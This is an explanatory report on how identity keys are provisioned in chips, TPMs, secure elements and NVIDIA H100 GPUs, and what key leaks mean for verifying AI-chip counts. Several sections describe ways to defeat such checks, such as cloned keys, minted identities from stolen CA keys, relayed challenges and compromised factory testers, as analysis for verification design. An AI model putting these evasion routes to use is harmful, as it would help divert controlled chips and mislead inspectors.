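# Identity keys provisioned at chip manufacture and the consequences of key leaks

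## Identity keys in chips and what they prove

An identity key is a secret number, unique to one chip, that the chip can use to prove who made it and which unit it is. Manufacturers set these keys before the chips leave the factory, in a step called provisioning, and add a device certificate, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. Laptop security chips, SIM cards, bank cards, phones, and the accelerators that train and run AI models all contain identity keys. For network equipment, *Secure Device Identity* (2018), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes a globally unique identifier that the manufacturer provides and the device protects from modification.

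Phone networks, banks and cloud operators use such keys to decide which devices to trust. This depends on the secrecy of both the keys and the more powerful keys used to certify them, and thieves, spy agencies and researchers have obtained both kinds. Governments that agreed to limit or count AI chips might want to use the same keys, but this would be harder because the party holding the chips could be the one that wants to cheat.

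Without identity keys, inspectors have to trust labels, which anyone can move. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The indictment, as summarised in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, alleges that thousands of dummy servers stood in the warehouse where the real ones should have been. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and a helper loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies, which were then shown to inspectors and, later, to auditors from the Department of Commerce. A serial number in the chip's memory is only slightly better than a sticker,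 because anyone who reads it once can repeat it indefinitely. To prove its identity, the chip has to show that it holds a secret without revealing that secret.

### Signatures and fresh challenges

Public-key cryptography makes this possible. The chip has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. A signature scheme then offers two operations:

- Sign(private key, message) produces a signature.
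- Verify(public key, message, signature) returns yes or no.

The scheme assumes that nobody can derive the private key from the public key, or produce a valid signature without the private key. *RTFM* (2024), a study of what makers of connected devices tell their developers, states that anyone who checks a device's signature with its public key can therefore conclude that the device possesses the private key.

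A signature on a fixed message would still be no better than the sticker, since an eavesdropper could record and replay it. So the verifier, whoever checks the chip, sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip signs it. According to the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, if the nonce in the answer matches the one the verifier sent, the chip must have signed after the verifier chose the number.

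The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Chips often sign a longer report, called an attestation, on their identity and the software they run. IETF's *REIM* (2026) defines the attestation nonce as a guard against replayed answers, and notes that some systems also use it to trigger new measurements. Without such a trigger, the report's contents may be stale. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) cautions that a nonce forces a new signature but does not make the other claims in the report new. For example, a chip that is working correctly can sign a report today containing measurements it took when it started up a month ago.

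### One check, from the chip to the root key

Anyone can generate a key pair, so a valid signature proves little until the verifier knows whose key produced it. Certificate authorities (CAs) provide this information by signing certificates that identify each key's holder. Richardson (2026) describes a three-level structure as quite common in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*. Verifiers trust the root key at the top without further proof, and this key signs the certificates of subordinate CAs. In chip manufacture, the subordinate CAs are provisioning CAs, often one per factory, and they sign the device certificates.

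Suppose that a verifier who already holds the manufacturer's public root key wants to check a chip with the serial number 417.

1. The verifier draws a fresh random number and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its identity key and returns the signature, its device certificate and the provisioning CA's certificate.
3. The verifier uses the public root key to check the signature on the provisioning CA's certificate. If it holds, the verifier can rely on the public key inside.
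4. With that public key the verifier checks the device certificate, and so obtains the public key that the manufacturer tied to chip 417.
5. With the chip's public key the verifier checks the signature on the random number, and compares the number with the one it sent.
6. The verifier looks up whether the manufacturer has revoked either certificate, that is, published a notice that nobody should accept it any longer.

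Pfaff's *Secure Device Identity Profile* divides this work into validating the certificate path and proving possession of the private key. Neither check is useful alone. Certificates are public, so a fraudster who has copied the one for chip 417 will pass every certificate check and fail only at the random-number challenge. Some chips add a link to the chain, but the logic is the same. In a TPM, the security chip in many computers, the endorsement key is used to vouch for other keys, and those keys sign the reports.

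The levels exist so that the root key can be protected without slowing the factory. Richardson describes root keys that owners keep offline in a hardware security module, a hardened device for storing keys, where getting a signature can take days or even months. Some owners sign as many subordinate certificates as they expect to need and then destroy the root's private key. An assembly line cannot wait that long for signatures, so the provisioning CA stays online, which makes it easier to attack. Manufacturers can limit the damage from a compromise by retiring each provisioning CA after a set period or number of chips.

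The IETF architecture also allows a verifier to use a database of the chips' public keys instead of a certificate chain. This database is in effect a key register, a closed list that the manufacturer records as it makes the chips. The verifier then trusts only the devices on the list, rather than everything the manufacturer's CA may ever sign.

### Three ways for a key to get into a chip

The check assumes that only the chip has the private key. Whether this is true depends on what happened in the factory. Richardson describes three basic methods of provisioning the key: injecting it into the chip ("broccoli"), generating it inside the chip ("avocado"), and computing it from a device secret ("carrot").

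With injection, a machine outside the chip generates the key pair and writes the private key into the chip. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes a typical sequence. A random number generator produces the private key, an algorithm computes the public key from it, and a CA signs the public key. The factory then puts the certificate into permanent memory, often write-once, and the private key into a secure element, a tamper-resistant part that stores keys. Injection lets factories check the quality of the random numbers and prepare keys and certificates in advance, so that the line never stops to wait for a signature.

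The drawback of injection is that the private key exists outside the chip. The staff who run the generator could have kept a copy, and so could anyone who broke into the equipment or tapped the path to the chip. Encrypting the key in transit gives only limited protection. The IETF architecture points out that the key must exist unencrypted somewhere, and that the key used to encrypt it must itself have been delivered securely, which raises the same problem again. Richardson adds that a factory can shorten the exposure by installing each key immediately and never storing it, but then loses much of the convenience that made injection attractive.

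Some designs promise to delete any copy of a key outside its device. In *Atlas* (2026), a system for authenticating connected devices from different vendors, each key pair goes into its device once and the server immediately discards any transient copy. The operator may well keep that promise, but an outsider cannot confirm it by examining the device, because copying a key leaves no trace on the chip.

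Generating the key pair inside the chip avoids this problem. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), a proposal for exceptional access to locked devices, uses this method. The manufacturer has the device's secure processor generate a new key pair. The processor keeps the private key in sealed storage and outputs the public key, which the manufacturer signs. If the chip behaves as specified, nobody in the factory can see or copy the private key.

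If a chip generates its own key with poor randomness, an attacker may be able to compute the private key without stealing it. Richardson observes that the device may lack a verifiable random number generator, and cites a case in which a survey of public keys revealed bad randomness and led to a successful attack on the private keys. Generating the key inside the chip also makes the public key a target. The factory must be sure that the key it signs came from the chip on the line and not from another device; otherwise, the IETF architecture warns, an attacker can obtain the manufacturer's endorsement for his own key. Segall, in *TPM Provisioning*, course slides on setting up these security chips, rates an impostor at this stage as a low risk with catastrophic damage, since all later trust depends on having tied the right key to the right chip.

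The third method fixes a random value in the chip, the unique device secret, and has the chip compute its keys from that value whenever it starts. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry specification that engineers know as DICE, gives this as one permitted formula:

derived value = HMAC(device secret, H(first code))

Here H is a hash function, which condenses the first code that the chip runs into a short fingerprint, and HMAC irreversibly mixes that fingerprint with the secret. The hardware then blocks access to the secret. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* builds on the same scheme in more detail. It derives one key pair from the secret alone, and the manufacturer certifies this pair as the chip's identity key. It derives a second pair from the secret and the software, so changing the software changes that pair.

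Who could have kept a copy of the secret depends on where it came from, and the Trusted Computing Group's definition allows that the manufacturer or the owner may know it. In the version that Richardson describes, the chip supplier generates a seed of at least 256 bits for each chip and sends the seeds to the device manufacturer in batches, often by physical courier. The manufacturer repeats the chip's computation, signs the resulting public key, and destroys the private key. By then, two companies and often a courier have held the means to compute every private key in the shipment. Pigweed includes a scheme with much less exposure, in which the chip combines at least 256 random bits of its own with at least 256 that the factory injects, so a worker who copied the factory's bits would still lack the chip's.

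The security of a key derived on the chip therefore depends on where the seed comes from. If a supplier provides it, the key is about as exposed as an injected one, while a seed made from random bits inside the chip brings the security close to that of a key generated there. A leaked device secret can be worse than a leaked key. In the formula above, the only other input is a fingerprint of the firmware, so a thief who has the secret and a copy of each new firmware version can keep computing the chip's derived values after every update.

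### What a passed check shows

When chip 417 passes, the verifier learns that something able to use the private key behind certificate 417 signed the random number after the verifier sent it. A replica server with no working chip in it could not produce that signature on its own.

The certificate records what the manufacturer vouched for at the factory, so it does not prove that the chip is still intact. Since then, someone may have opened the package, disturbed the power supply to induce errors, or measured the chip's power use to work out the key. The IETF architecture lists protection against such attacks only for highly protected hardware.

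The signed answer also doesn't show where the chip is. Relaying is an ordinary part of attestation, and in the IETF's own examples an intermediary passes the nonce to the device and the signed answer back. Unless the inspector controlled the connection, a dummy server with a hidden network connection could forward the inspector's challenge to the real machine on another continent and return a valid answer. The check can't detect copied keys either, because a signature looks the same whether one device holds the key or fifty do.

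### Five levels of key loss

The damage depends on which key leaks. "Loss" here means that someone else obtains the key. Richardson separately discusses the case where the owner only loses access to it, which prevents new signatures but leaves the old ones trustworthy.

| Key lost | Direct consequence |
|---|---|
| One device's identity key | The thief can pose as that one device |
| A batch key, one secret key in many devices | The thief can pose as a member of the batch, and revocation shuts out all the honest members too |
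| A provisioning CA key | The thief can issue valid device certificates for any number of chips that do not exist |
| A root key | The thief can set up provisioning CAs of his own, and verifiers must stop trusting the root |
| A firmware signing key | Every chip or board that trusts the key accepts the thief's software as the vendor's |

According to Richardson, phone makers deliberately load the same batch key into a large number of phones so that each phone can prove its model without letting anyone track the individual handset.

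The holder of a stolen CA key can invent devices. Richardson notes that the holder can also impersonate any particular device by forging a certificate that ties its identity to the holder's own key. If the same key signs the revocation list, the holder can revoke genuine devices as well. If the root key is stolen, it has to be replaced in every verifier, and genuine chips also need new certificates because their existing ones lead up to the old root. Some of those certificates are in memory that nobody can rewrite.

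If a firmware signing key leaks, each chip can still prove which unit it is, because the identity keys may all still be secret, but the software on it may be the thief's. Richardson ranks the update key above any key stored in a device because its compromise affects every device at once. Replacing it can mean a recall, or new hardware if the manufacturer burned the matching public key into the processor. A chip that follows the DICE formula would derive a different value under the thief's firmware. A verifier could notice the change if it compares software fingerprints with an approved list, but not if it accepts anything with the vendor's signature.

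Someone can also obtain false certificates without any theft, by persuading a CA to sign them. Richardson considers this less serious than theft because the CA can revoke the bad certificates without starting again from scratch. That holds only when the CA's operator is the victim, since an operator who signs false certificates on purpose has no reason to revoke them.

### Clones and minted identities

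Suppose a manufacturer has made 1,000 chips, with serial numbers from 1 to 1,000. An attacker extracts the identity key of chip 417 and loads it into an ordinary computer. The computer is now a clone of the chip, because it answers using a copy of the chip's key, under a genuine certificate. Another attacker steals the provisioning CA key, generates a new key pair and signs a certificate for chip 1,001, which does not exist. This is a minted identity, and its certificate chain is valid.

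If the manufacturer closes its register of public keys after the thousandth chip, a verifier can use it to detect number 1,001 immediately. The verifier can also detect a forged certificate that gives number 417 a new key, because the register lists a different public key for that chip. The register can't expose a clone of number 417, because the clone uses the public key listed for the original. The verifier's best chance of detecting the clone is to see number 417 answer in two places at once, but the owner can prevent this by switching off the original or hiding it where no inspector sends a challenge. If the verifier does detect the clone, revoking the certificate stops both the clone and the genuine chip.

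## How TPMs and secure elements get their keys in the factory

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in many computers, has an identity key called the endorsement key (EK). The standards allow parties other than the chip's manufacturer to install and certify this key. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), which laboratories use to evaluate TPMs for personal computers, a chip may reach the computer maker with no EK, with an EK but no certificate, or with both. TPMs therefore differ in who could have copied the key and who vouches for it.

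### The seed and the endorsement key

A TPM computes its EK from a random number, the endorsement primary seed, which is different in every chip. The rules are in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a public draft of version 2.6; the Trusted Computing Group released version 2.7 in March 2026. The seed must have at least twice as many bits as the security strength of any algorithm in the chip, so a TPM whose strongest algorithm offers 128 bits of security needs a seed of at least 256 bits. The computation is:

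EK pair = KDF(endorsement primary seed, template)

A TPM uses a key derivation function (KDF) to compute its endorsement key (EK) from a secret seed and a public template. The template lists settings such as the key's algorithm and permitted uses. The same seed and template always give the same key pair, so the TPM can discard the EK to save memory and compute it again later. It can also have several EKs, one for each template.

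The TPM may generate the seed itself, or its manufacturer may generate the seed outside the chip and inject it. If a TPM powers up without a seed, it generates one. Injection carries the risk that a copy of the seed exists outside the chip. Generating the seed inside the chip avoids that risk, but flawed software can still compute weak keys, as it did in some Infineon chips.

Someone who copies the seed can compute the chip's EK for every template, so switching to another algorithm does not protect the owner. An ordinary firmware update does not help either, because it preserves the seed. Some TPMs have a command that replaces the seed, but this makes the old EKs and their certificates useless, and the owner then has to find someone willing to certify the new key. The Trusted Computing Group requires a permanent seed for TPMs in equipment such as servers and routers, because the device's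 identity depends on the EK.

Newer TPMs can offer a partial remedy, the firmware-limited EK. Much as in DICE, the TPM's bootloader (the small program that starts its firmware) combines a fingerprint of that firmware with a secret that only the bootloader can read. The TPM derives the EK from the result, so old firmware with a security flaw cannot derive the repaired version's key. In one design, the bootloader also signs the certificate for this EK, so every chip contains a small CA. The manufacturer has to endorse the bootloader's signing key, and anyone who extracted that signing key could certify their own EKs.

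### What the EK certificate contains

To certify an EK, the manufacturer sends the public half to its provisioning CA. SEALSQ, a maker of secure chips, describes an offline root and a subordinate CA that signs only EK certificates. The certificate has the standard format that websites also use, with these required contents:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer and serial number | The CA that signed, and a number it uses only once |
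| Validity | First and last day |
| Subject | A unique name for the TPM, or nothing |
| Public key | The public EK and its algorithm |
| Alternative name | TPM manufacturer, model, and firmware version at the time of signing |
| Basic constraints | A statement that the holder is not a CA |
| Authority key identifier | Which of the issuer's keys signed |
| Key usage | Encryption, key agreement or signing |

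Because the certificate states that its holder is not a CA, the owner of a genuine TPM cannot use its EK to certify other devices. The profile has templates for 2048-, 3072- and 4096-bit RSA keys, for elliptic-curve keys on the American curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, and for the Chinese SM2 algorithm. Manufacturers may also use any other public-key algorithm that the specification for their type of device supports. The Trusted Computing Group announced support for EKs that use ML-KEM, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (March 2026).

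*Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, a user guide for the VPN software strongSwan, includes an Intel certificate with an empty subject field and the manufacturer code 494E5443, which is "INTC" in ASCII. The issuer is an intermediate CA whose name refers to one Intel product line. The certificate is valid from September 2019 to January 2050, longer than the 5 to 10 years that the Trusted Computing Group considers typical for PCs. For TPMs in servers and similar equipment, the group recommends an expiry date in the year 9999. Expiry will therefore rarely take a stolen EK out of use, so verifiers have to rely on revocation.

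The profile for EK certificates makes the address of a revocation list optional. Intel includes one, but other manufacturers can leave it out. The profile also prescribes no procedure for recovering from the compromise of a CA. An early version of the profile let the issuer state whether the EK came from inside or outside the chip, and at which company, but the Trusted Computing Group now advises issuers to omit this. A verifier can still read a flag in the TPM that records whether the chip generated its own seed, but then has to trust the chip to report it correctly.

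The manufacturer usually writes the certificate into the TPM's permanent memory, at an address the standard reserves for the key's algorithm. Software reads the certificate, has the TPM recompute the EK, and checks that the two public keys match. If the TPM lacks space, the certificate can be stored elsewhere, since it is not secret. The manufacturer may add the intermediate CA certificates but never the root. A verifier has to get the root from a trusted source, since a fake chip could otherwise supply a fake root and pass every later check.

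### Why the endorsement key decrypts

The Trusted Computing Group recommends that the endorsement key (EK) in a user's device only decrypt. Signing a verifier's random number with the EK would be the simplest way for a TPM to prove its identity, but every website or employer that received such a signature from a personal computer could recognise the same machine for as long as the TPM lasted. The TPM instead creates separate attestation keys to sign reports, and the owner can use a different one for each purpose.

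This leaves the verifier with a signing key that anyone could have made. To tie it to a genuine TPM, a CA uses an exchange called credential activation, which the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) sets out in four steps:

1. The computer has its TPM create an attestation key, and sends the public half to the CA with the EK certificate.
2. The CA checks the certificate and encrypts a random secret to the public EK, together with a fingerprint of the attestation key.
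3. The TPM decrypts the message with its EK. It releases the secret only if it holds the attestation key with that fingerprint, and the computer sends the secret back.
4. The CA compares the secret with the one it chose, and signs a certificate for the attestation key.

From then on the attestation key can sign reports, and the verifiers who read them never see the EK. Only the CA can link the two keys, and the owner can prevent even that by submitting several genuine EK certificates, only one of which is his own. The CA encrypts the same secret to each EK and learns only that one of these TPMs answered. This protects the owner's privacy, but it also prevents the CA from noticing two machines using the same stolen EK.

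Step 3 depends on the TPM releasing the secret only for a key it holds. Someone with a copy of the EK can decrypt the secret on an ordinary computer, which skips that check. They can then obtain valid certificates for as many signing keys as they like and load those keys into any number of machines.

A faulty TPM can let an attacker obtain certificates for falsified keys even while the endorsement key (EK) stays secret. In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the reference code for TPMs that allowed this for an attacker with administrator-level access to a computer. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, described a related weakness that might let such an attacker decrypt messages meant for an RSA EK. The EK certificates were genuine, so checking them more carefully would not have helped.

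As one defence, the group recommends the newer exchange it published in October 2025. The CA sends a temporary secret key, encrypted to the EK, and the TPM uses it to authenticate a statement about the attestation key. Each statement includes the TPM's firmware version, so the CA can refuse versions with known vulnerabilities. CAs also need to add a check for falsified keys, which protects them even against unpatched TPMs.

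Privacy matters less in servers, network equipment and printers, and the operator wants to identify each unit. The Trusted Computing Group allows the EK in these devices to be used for signing, which makes the exchange with encrypted secrets unnecessary. An inspector who wanted to count machines would have the same priorities as these operators.

### The keys a computer maker adds

An EK certificate shows that a TPM is genuine but not which computer it is in. The computer's maker can record that in a platform certificate, which ties the TPM to the computer's board. The maker can also have the TPM create two more keys. The initial device identity key, or IDevID, identifies the product when it connects to a network, and the initial attestation key signs reports about the product's software. The maker certifies both keys, so the owner of a network switch, for example, can check that the switch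 came from the company on the label.

Before signing an IDevID certificate, the computer maker has to know that the request comes from a TPM it bought. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that the maker keep a list of the EK certificates of all those TPMs. If a TPM's EK can sign, the TPM uses it to sign the request, and the maker checks that the EK is on the list. Someone who stole the TPM manufacturer's CA key could create an EK certificate with a valid signature, but the computer maker would reject the request because the certificate wouldn't belong to a TPM it had bought.

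Some chip makers take over this step. According to its *ST33KTPM-IDevID provisioning profile ST1 description*, STMicroelectronics supplies TPMs that already contain both key pairs, with certificates from its own CA. The computer maker doesn't need its own CA for these keys, but more depends on the chip maker's CA.

Data-centre operators can certify devices again when they arrive. In a draft from the Open Compute Project, in which data-centre companies develop common hardware specifications, the operator checks a device against the vendor's certificate once, then issues its own certificate. If someone later steals the vendor's CA key, the operator can still trust the machines it already has. The theft would still put new deliveries in doubt, and an operator that had accepted a fake device at the start would have given it a valid certificate.

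### Certificates for chips that have left their maker

TPMs are often manufactured without an EK certificate, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Infrastructure CMC Profile for EK/Platform Certificate Enrollment for TPMv1.2 Specification*, which covers how to certify an older generation of TPMs after manufacture. Someone other than the manufacturer then has to decide whether a public key received over a network really came from a TPM.

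In *Securely creating an endorsement certificate in an insecure environment* (2013), Catherman, Challener and Hoff of IBM patented a solution for a computer maker that keeps its certificate server in a secure building but has its machines assembled in a distant plant, perhaps by a contractor with weaker security. With 1,000 machines on the line, the server receives 1,000 public keys and cannot tell whether an intruder has added one of his own. The intruder would not need to steal the CA key, because the server would sign his key for him.

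Their remedy is a secret that the TPM manufacturer puts into every chip of a batch and also sends to the server. When the TPM creates its EK, it outputs the public key and this value:

digest = H(public EK, batch secret)

The digest is the output of a hash function, so it doesn't reveal the secret. The TPM then destroys its copy of the secret. The server recomputes the digest using its own copy and signs a certificate only if the two digests match.

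In the patent's examples, the chips that share a secret are either a batch of 1,000 or all those made in six hours, perhaps 1,500. Smaller batches give an attacker less time to discover the secret while it is still useful, but the factory has to load a new one more often. An attacker who discovers the secret can produce a correct digest for any key. A server that also counted certificates would detect the 1,001st request from a batch of 1,000, unless the attacker had removed a real chip from the line to keep the total at 1,000.

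*Method for Securely Creating an Endorsement Certificate in an Insecure Environment* (Catherman, Challener and Hoff, 2008), a companion application, adds a record of failed requests. The server tells TPM manufacturers with too many failures to improve their security. The record would reveal someone guessing at the secret but not a thief who already had it, because requests with the right secret would not fail.

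Customers can avoid much of this uncertainty by getting the public keys early. *Device provisioning*, a Microsoft Azure guide for companies that build TPMs into connected devices, suggests asking the TPM manufacturer for a list of the public EKs with the shipment. Otherwise the device maker can read the keys when it installs the chip, or at the latest when it loads the software. If another company loads the software, Microsoft advises reading the keys before then. The guide also mentions letting the TPM manufacturer add its chips directly to the customer's list of accepted devices, but warns that this requires some trust. A manufacturer with that access could add chips it never delivered.

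### Firmware TPMs

Some computers have no separate TPM chip and instead use a firmware TPM, a protected program on the main processor that does the same work. Some processor makers certify the EK themselves, and the Intel certificate described above belongs to a firmware TPM. On other platforms, the company that builds the board, or a supplier it hires, must provide the certificate. NVIDIA's *fTPM Provisioning* describes this process for Jetson, a family of small computer modules for robots and other machines.

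The supplier's server generates a random 256-bit secret for each device, which NVIDIA calls KDK0, and a second random number, the EPS seed. The factory burns KDK0 into fuses, tiny one-time switches in the processor. The EPS seed goes into a data file for that device. The device computes its endorsement primary seed in stages:

1. silicon ID = KDF(KDK0, serial number)
2. firmware TPM seed = KDF(silicon ID, fixed text)
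3. root seed = KDF(firmware TPM seed, fixed text)
4. endorsement primary seed = KDF(root seed, serial number, EPS seed)

The supplier needs the public EK to request a certificate before the device exists as a working TPM. The server therefore does the whole computation itself, obtains the certificates, and adds them to the data file. For a time, it holds the complete identity of every device in the order. NVIDIA advises the supplier to work in a secure environment and to discard KDK0 once the fuse data and certificates are ready. As with an injected key, nobody can confirm from the finished device that the supplier followed this advice.

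The two random numbers travel separately. The supplier sends the EPS seed to the device maker in an unencrypted file, and the device maker adds its own keys and then encrypts the file. KDK0 reaches the factory only inside encrypted and signed fuse data. Someone who intercepts the unencrypted file cannot compute the EK without KDK0. But NVIDIA notes that one company usually plays both roles and can do all the work in one place. A single intruder might then collect both numbers.

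NVIDIA also requires the CA to verify that the key resides in the firmware TPM before signing, and suggests checking the signature on the request. With this offline method, the server generated the key, so a valid signature shows only that the requester has the private key, and the check would pass even if no device existed. NVIDIA plans an online method in which the device takes part in the exchange with the CA, but the described release supports only the offline method.

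### Secure elements and the provisioning line

A company that makes door locks or thermostats rarely has a secure factory, but it can buy secure elements with the keys already inside from chip makers such as Microchip and NXP. The customer can use the chip maker's standard certificates or have certificates issued under its own CA, so that its servers accept only its own products. In the second case, the customer's root CA typically certifies a provisioning CA whose private key stays in a hardware security module at the chip maker's plant.

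The production line already has testers that make electrical contact with every chip, and they can provision the chip through the same contact. The chip generates a key pair and outputs the public key. A hardware security module signs a device certificate, and the tester writes it into the chip. The CA key never leaves the module, but the module signs whatever an authorised tester sends. An intruder who controls the tester can therefore create identities without stealing any key. Catherman and colleagues saw this problem in their distant assembly plant. A limit on signatures per order would restrict the intruder to a few extra certificates.

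Factories test chips on the wafer, before cutting it up, and again after packaging. If the chip maker provisions keys at wafer test, it may be able to keep the security modules at its own site. The chips then travel to the packaging plant with valid identities, and some will fail the final test. Provisioning at final test leaves fewer rejected chips with valid identities, but the modules have to be at the packaging plant, which often belongs to another company.

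A chip that fails a factory test can still answer an authentication challenge. Suppose the module signs 10,000 certificates and 200 of the chips later fail. A worker who steals some of those 200 has devices with genuine keys that no customer has a record of. To prevent this, the factory has to destroy the rejects and either revoke their certificates or leave their public keys off the list it gives the customer. The number of signatures in its logs should equal the number of chips shipped plus the number destroyed.

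### Who handles the secret, and what auditors check

| Step | Who can see or copy a secret |
|---|---|
| TPM or secure element generates its own seed or key | Nobody outside the chip, if it works as designed |
| Manufacturer injects a TPM's seed | Staff and equipment that generate, carry or load the seed |
| CA signs the device certificate | Nobody sees the chip's secret; whoever controls the signing module can mint identities |
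| Computer maker certifies chips by batch secret | The TPM manufacturer and the computer maker both know the batch secret, but not the EK |
| Supplier prepares a firmware TPM | The supplier's server has everything; the device maker has the EPS seed |
| Factory burns the firmware TPM's fuses | The factory handles KDK0 in encrypted form |

Independent laboratories check part of this process under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. For PC TPMs, the Trusted Computing Group requires an evaluation that covers the chip's development and its manufacture up to delivery to the computer maker. The laboratory also tests how well the chip resists attack. The December 2025 version of the requirements is stricter about security at the development and production sites.

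The evaluation can cover how a TPM's EK and certificate were provisioned if the TPM ships with them. It doesn't cover the work of anyone who certifies the EK later, or of the computer maker that installs an IDevID. For EK certificates issued after the TPM ships, the Trusted Computing Group's EK profile sets only a general condition that the issuer must be satisfied that the key came from a compliant TPM or entered it by a process that the evaluation describes.

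Even a full evaluation examines procedures and samples but does not track each seed, so a manufacturer that injects seeds could pass the evaluation and later start keeping copies of the seeds.

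## The identity keys of Nvidia's data-centre chips

The rules for provisioning a TPM are public, though outsiders cannot confirm that a manufacturer followed them. NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) train and run many of the largest AI models, has published much less about how its chips get their keys. The public sources are its product documentation, some open source code, and attempts by researchers to reconstruct the rest.

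Most of that work concerns the H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. NVIDIA wanted customers to be able to rent an H100 without exposing their data to the company that operates the machine, which is called confidential computing. Before the customer's software sends anything, it checks that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how this check operates, and speculated openly about what their experiments could not show. For a later version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues captured the certificates and signed reports by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. The certificate chain is therefore well established, but much of their account of what happens inside the chip is inferred from patents, a conference talk and a forum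 post by an NVIDIA engineer.

### Five certificates and a key in fuses

The H100's chain has five certificates, two more than the chain for chip 417.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The root key itself | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | Root CA | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | Model CA | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | Provisioner CA | The GPU |
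| Attestation | The GPU's device identity key | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with a local copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns the device identity key into fuses while manufacturing the chip, and only one security processor on the GPU can read it. They base this on NVIDIA's patents, but patents describe what a company might build and are often broader than any product. The later version of their paper repeats the claim, still without anyone having examined the fuses. Each H100 certainly has its own identity key, since the researchers extracted the certificate for one. The key is probably stored in fuses, but this remains an inference.

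When the GPU starts, it goes through roughly these steps, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct them:

1. The GPU's first security processor checks its own firmware using code fixed in the silicon. On some boards a separate Microchip security chip checks the same firmware.
2. The driver hands this processor the first piece of firmware for the GPU's control processor. The security processor verifies NVIDIA's signature before letting the firmware run.
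3. The GPU mixes a secret from its fuses with fingerprints of the firmware to compute an attestation key pair.
4. The device identity key signs a certificate for the public attestation key.

In outline:

attestation key pair = KDF(fused secret, firmware fingerprints)

attestation certificate = Sign(device identity key, public attestation key and firmware fingerprint)

This is close to the DICE scheme. A firmware update gives the GPU a new attestation key, and the GPU certifies that key itself, so neither the factory nor an NVIDIA server has to take part. The researchers could not determine which processor signs the key, because the patents and the conference talk name different ones. They argue that this makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that the customer has to trust anyway.

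Much less is known about Blackwell, the next generation. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that Blackwell can start its control processor through a different security processor, which would suggest that NVIDIA is moving its security functions around. They did not trace Blackwell's certificates. NVIDIA's own list of checks still includes a test that the GPU's architecture is "either AMPERE or HOPPER" (Ampere is the generation before Hopper). Blackwell and later chips may well use the same kind of chain, but NVIDIA does not appear to have published it.

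### What the verifier checks, and what NVIDIA runs

To check an H100, the verifier starts by confirming each certificate's signature and expiry date and querying an online NVIDIA service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The service uses a standard protocol, OCSP, and returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier also checks the response's signature and nonce, so nobody can replay an old "good" response after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate.

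The GPU then uses the attestation key to sign its report together with a second nonce from the verifier. The report can hold up to 64 measurements, each a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and it identifies the driver and board firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of approved values for those versions and compares them with the report. It also checks that the firmware fingerprint in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. The results include the GPU's model, an identifier for the unit, and whether its debugging features are switched on.

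An inspector who wanted to count GPUs could use that identifier, but NVIDIA's list of checks does not include looking up the GPU in a register of all those made. The revocation service could serve the same purpose if it returned "unknown" for every certificate that NVIDIA had no record of issuing. The OCSP standard does not require this, and a service may return "good" for any certificate that hasn't been revoked. Whether a minted H100 would pass depends partly on how NVIDIA's service handles certificates it has no record of, which the list of checks does not specify.

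NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, a form of revocation that it can later lift. While the certificate is on hold, the verifier adds a warning to its results, and the customer has to decide how to respond.

Customers can run the verifier themselves or use NVIDIA's remote attestation service. Even those who run it themselves need NVIDIA's certificate revocation data and its lists of approved firmware. A government that relied on these checks would depend on one company to certify the chips, determine which certificates are still valid and approve firmware.

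### Who signs in the factory

The names of the H100's certificates suggest that a provisioner CA signs for each GPU at the factory. NVIDIA's documentation for its networking products gives a clearer picture of how such a chain is organised. Its switch trays, units of network switches that slide into a rack, each contain a TPM, and NVIDIA certifies the key with which that TPM signs reports. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes four levels:

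| Level | Key | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity root CA | An internal NVIDIA service |
| 2 | Intermediate CA for TPM identities | NVIDIA's headquarters |
| 3 | Provisioning CAs | Several for each manufacturing facility |
| 4 | Attestation key | The TPM in the tray |

The third-level keys sign the device certificates, so they can create new identities. They are also the most numerous keys and the furthest from headquarters. Because each facility has several, NVIDIA can revoke one without invalidating the certificates of every chip the facility has made, but it also has more keys to guard.

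The TPM in the tray also has an endorsement key, which the TPM's manufacturer certifies. A thief with one of NVIDIA's provisioning keys could certify a fake tray's attestation key but not a fake endorsement key. If the verifier checked both, the thief would need a genuine TPM for each fake tray, a modest obstacle because TPMs are cheap. The H100's certificate chain involves no second manufacturer.

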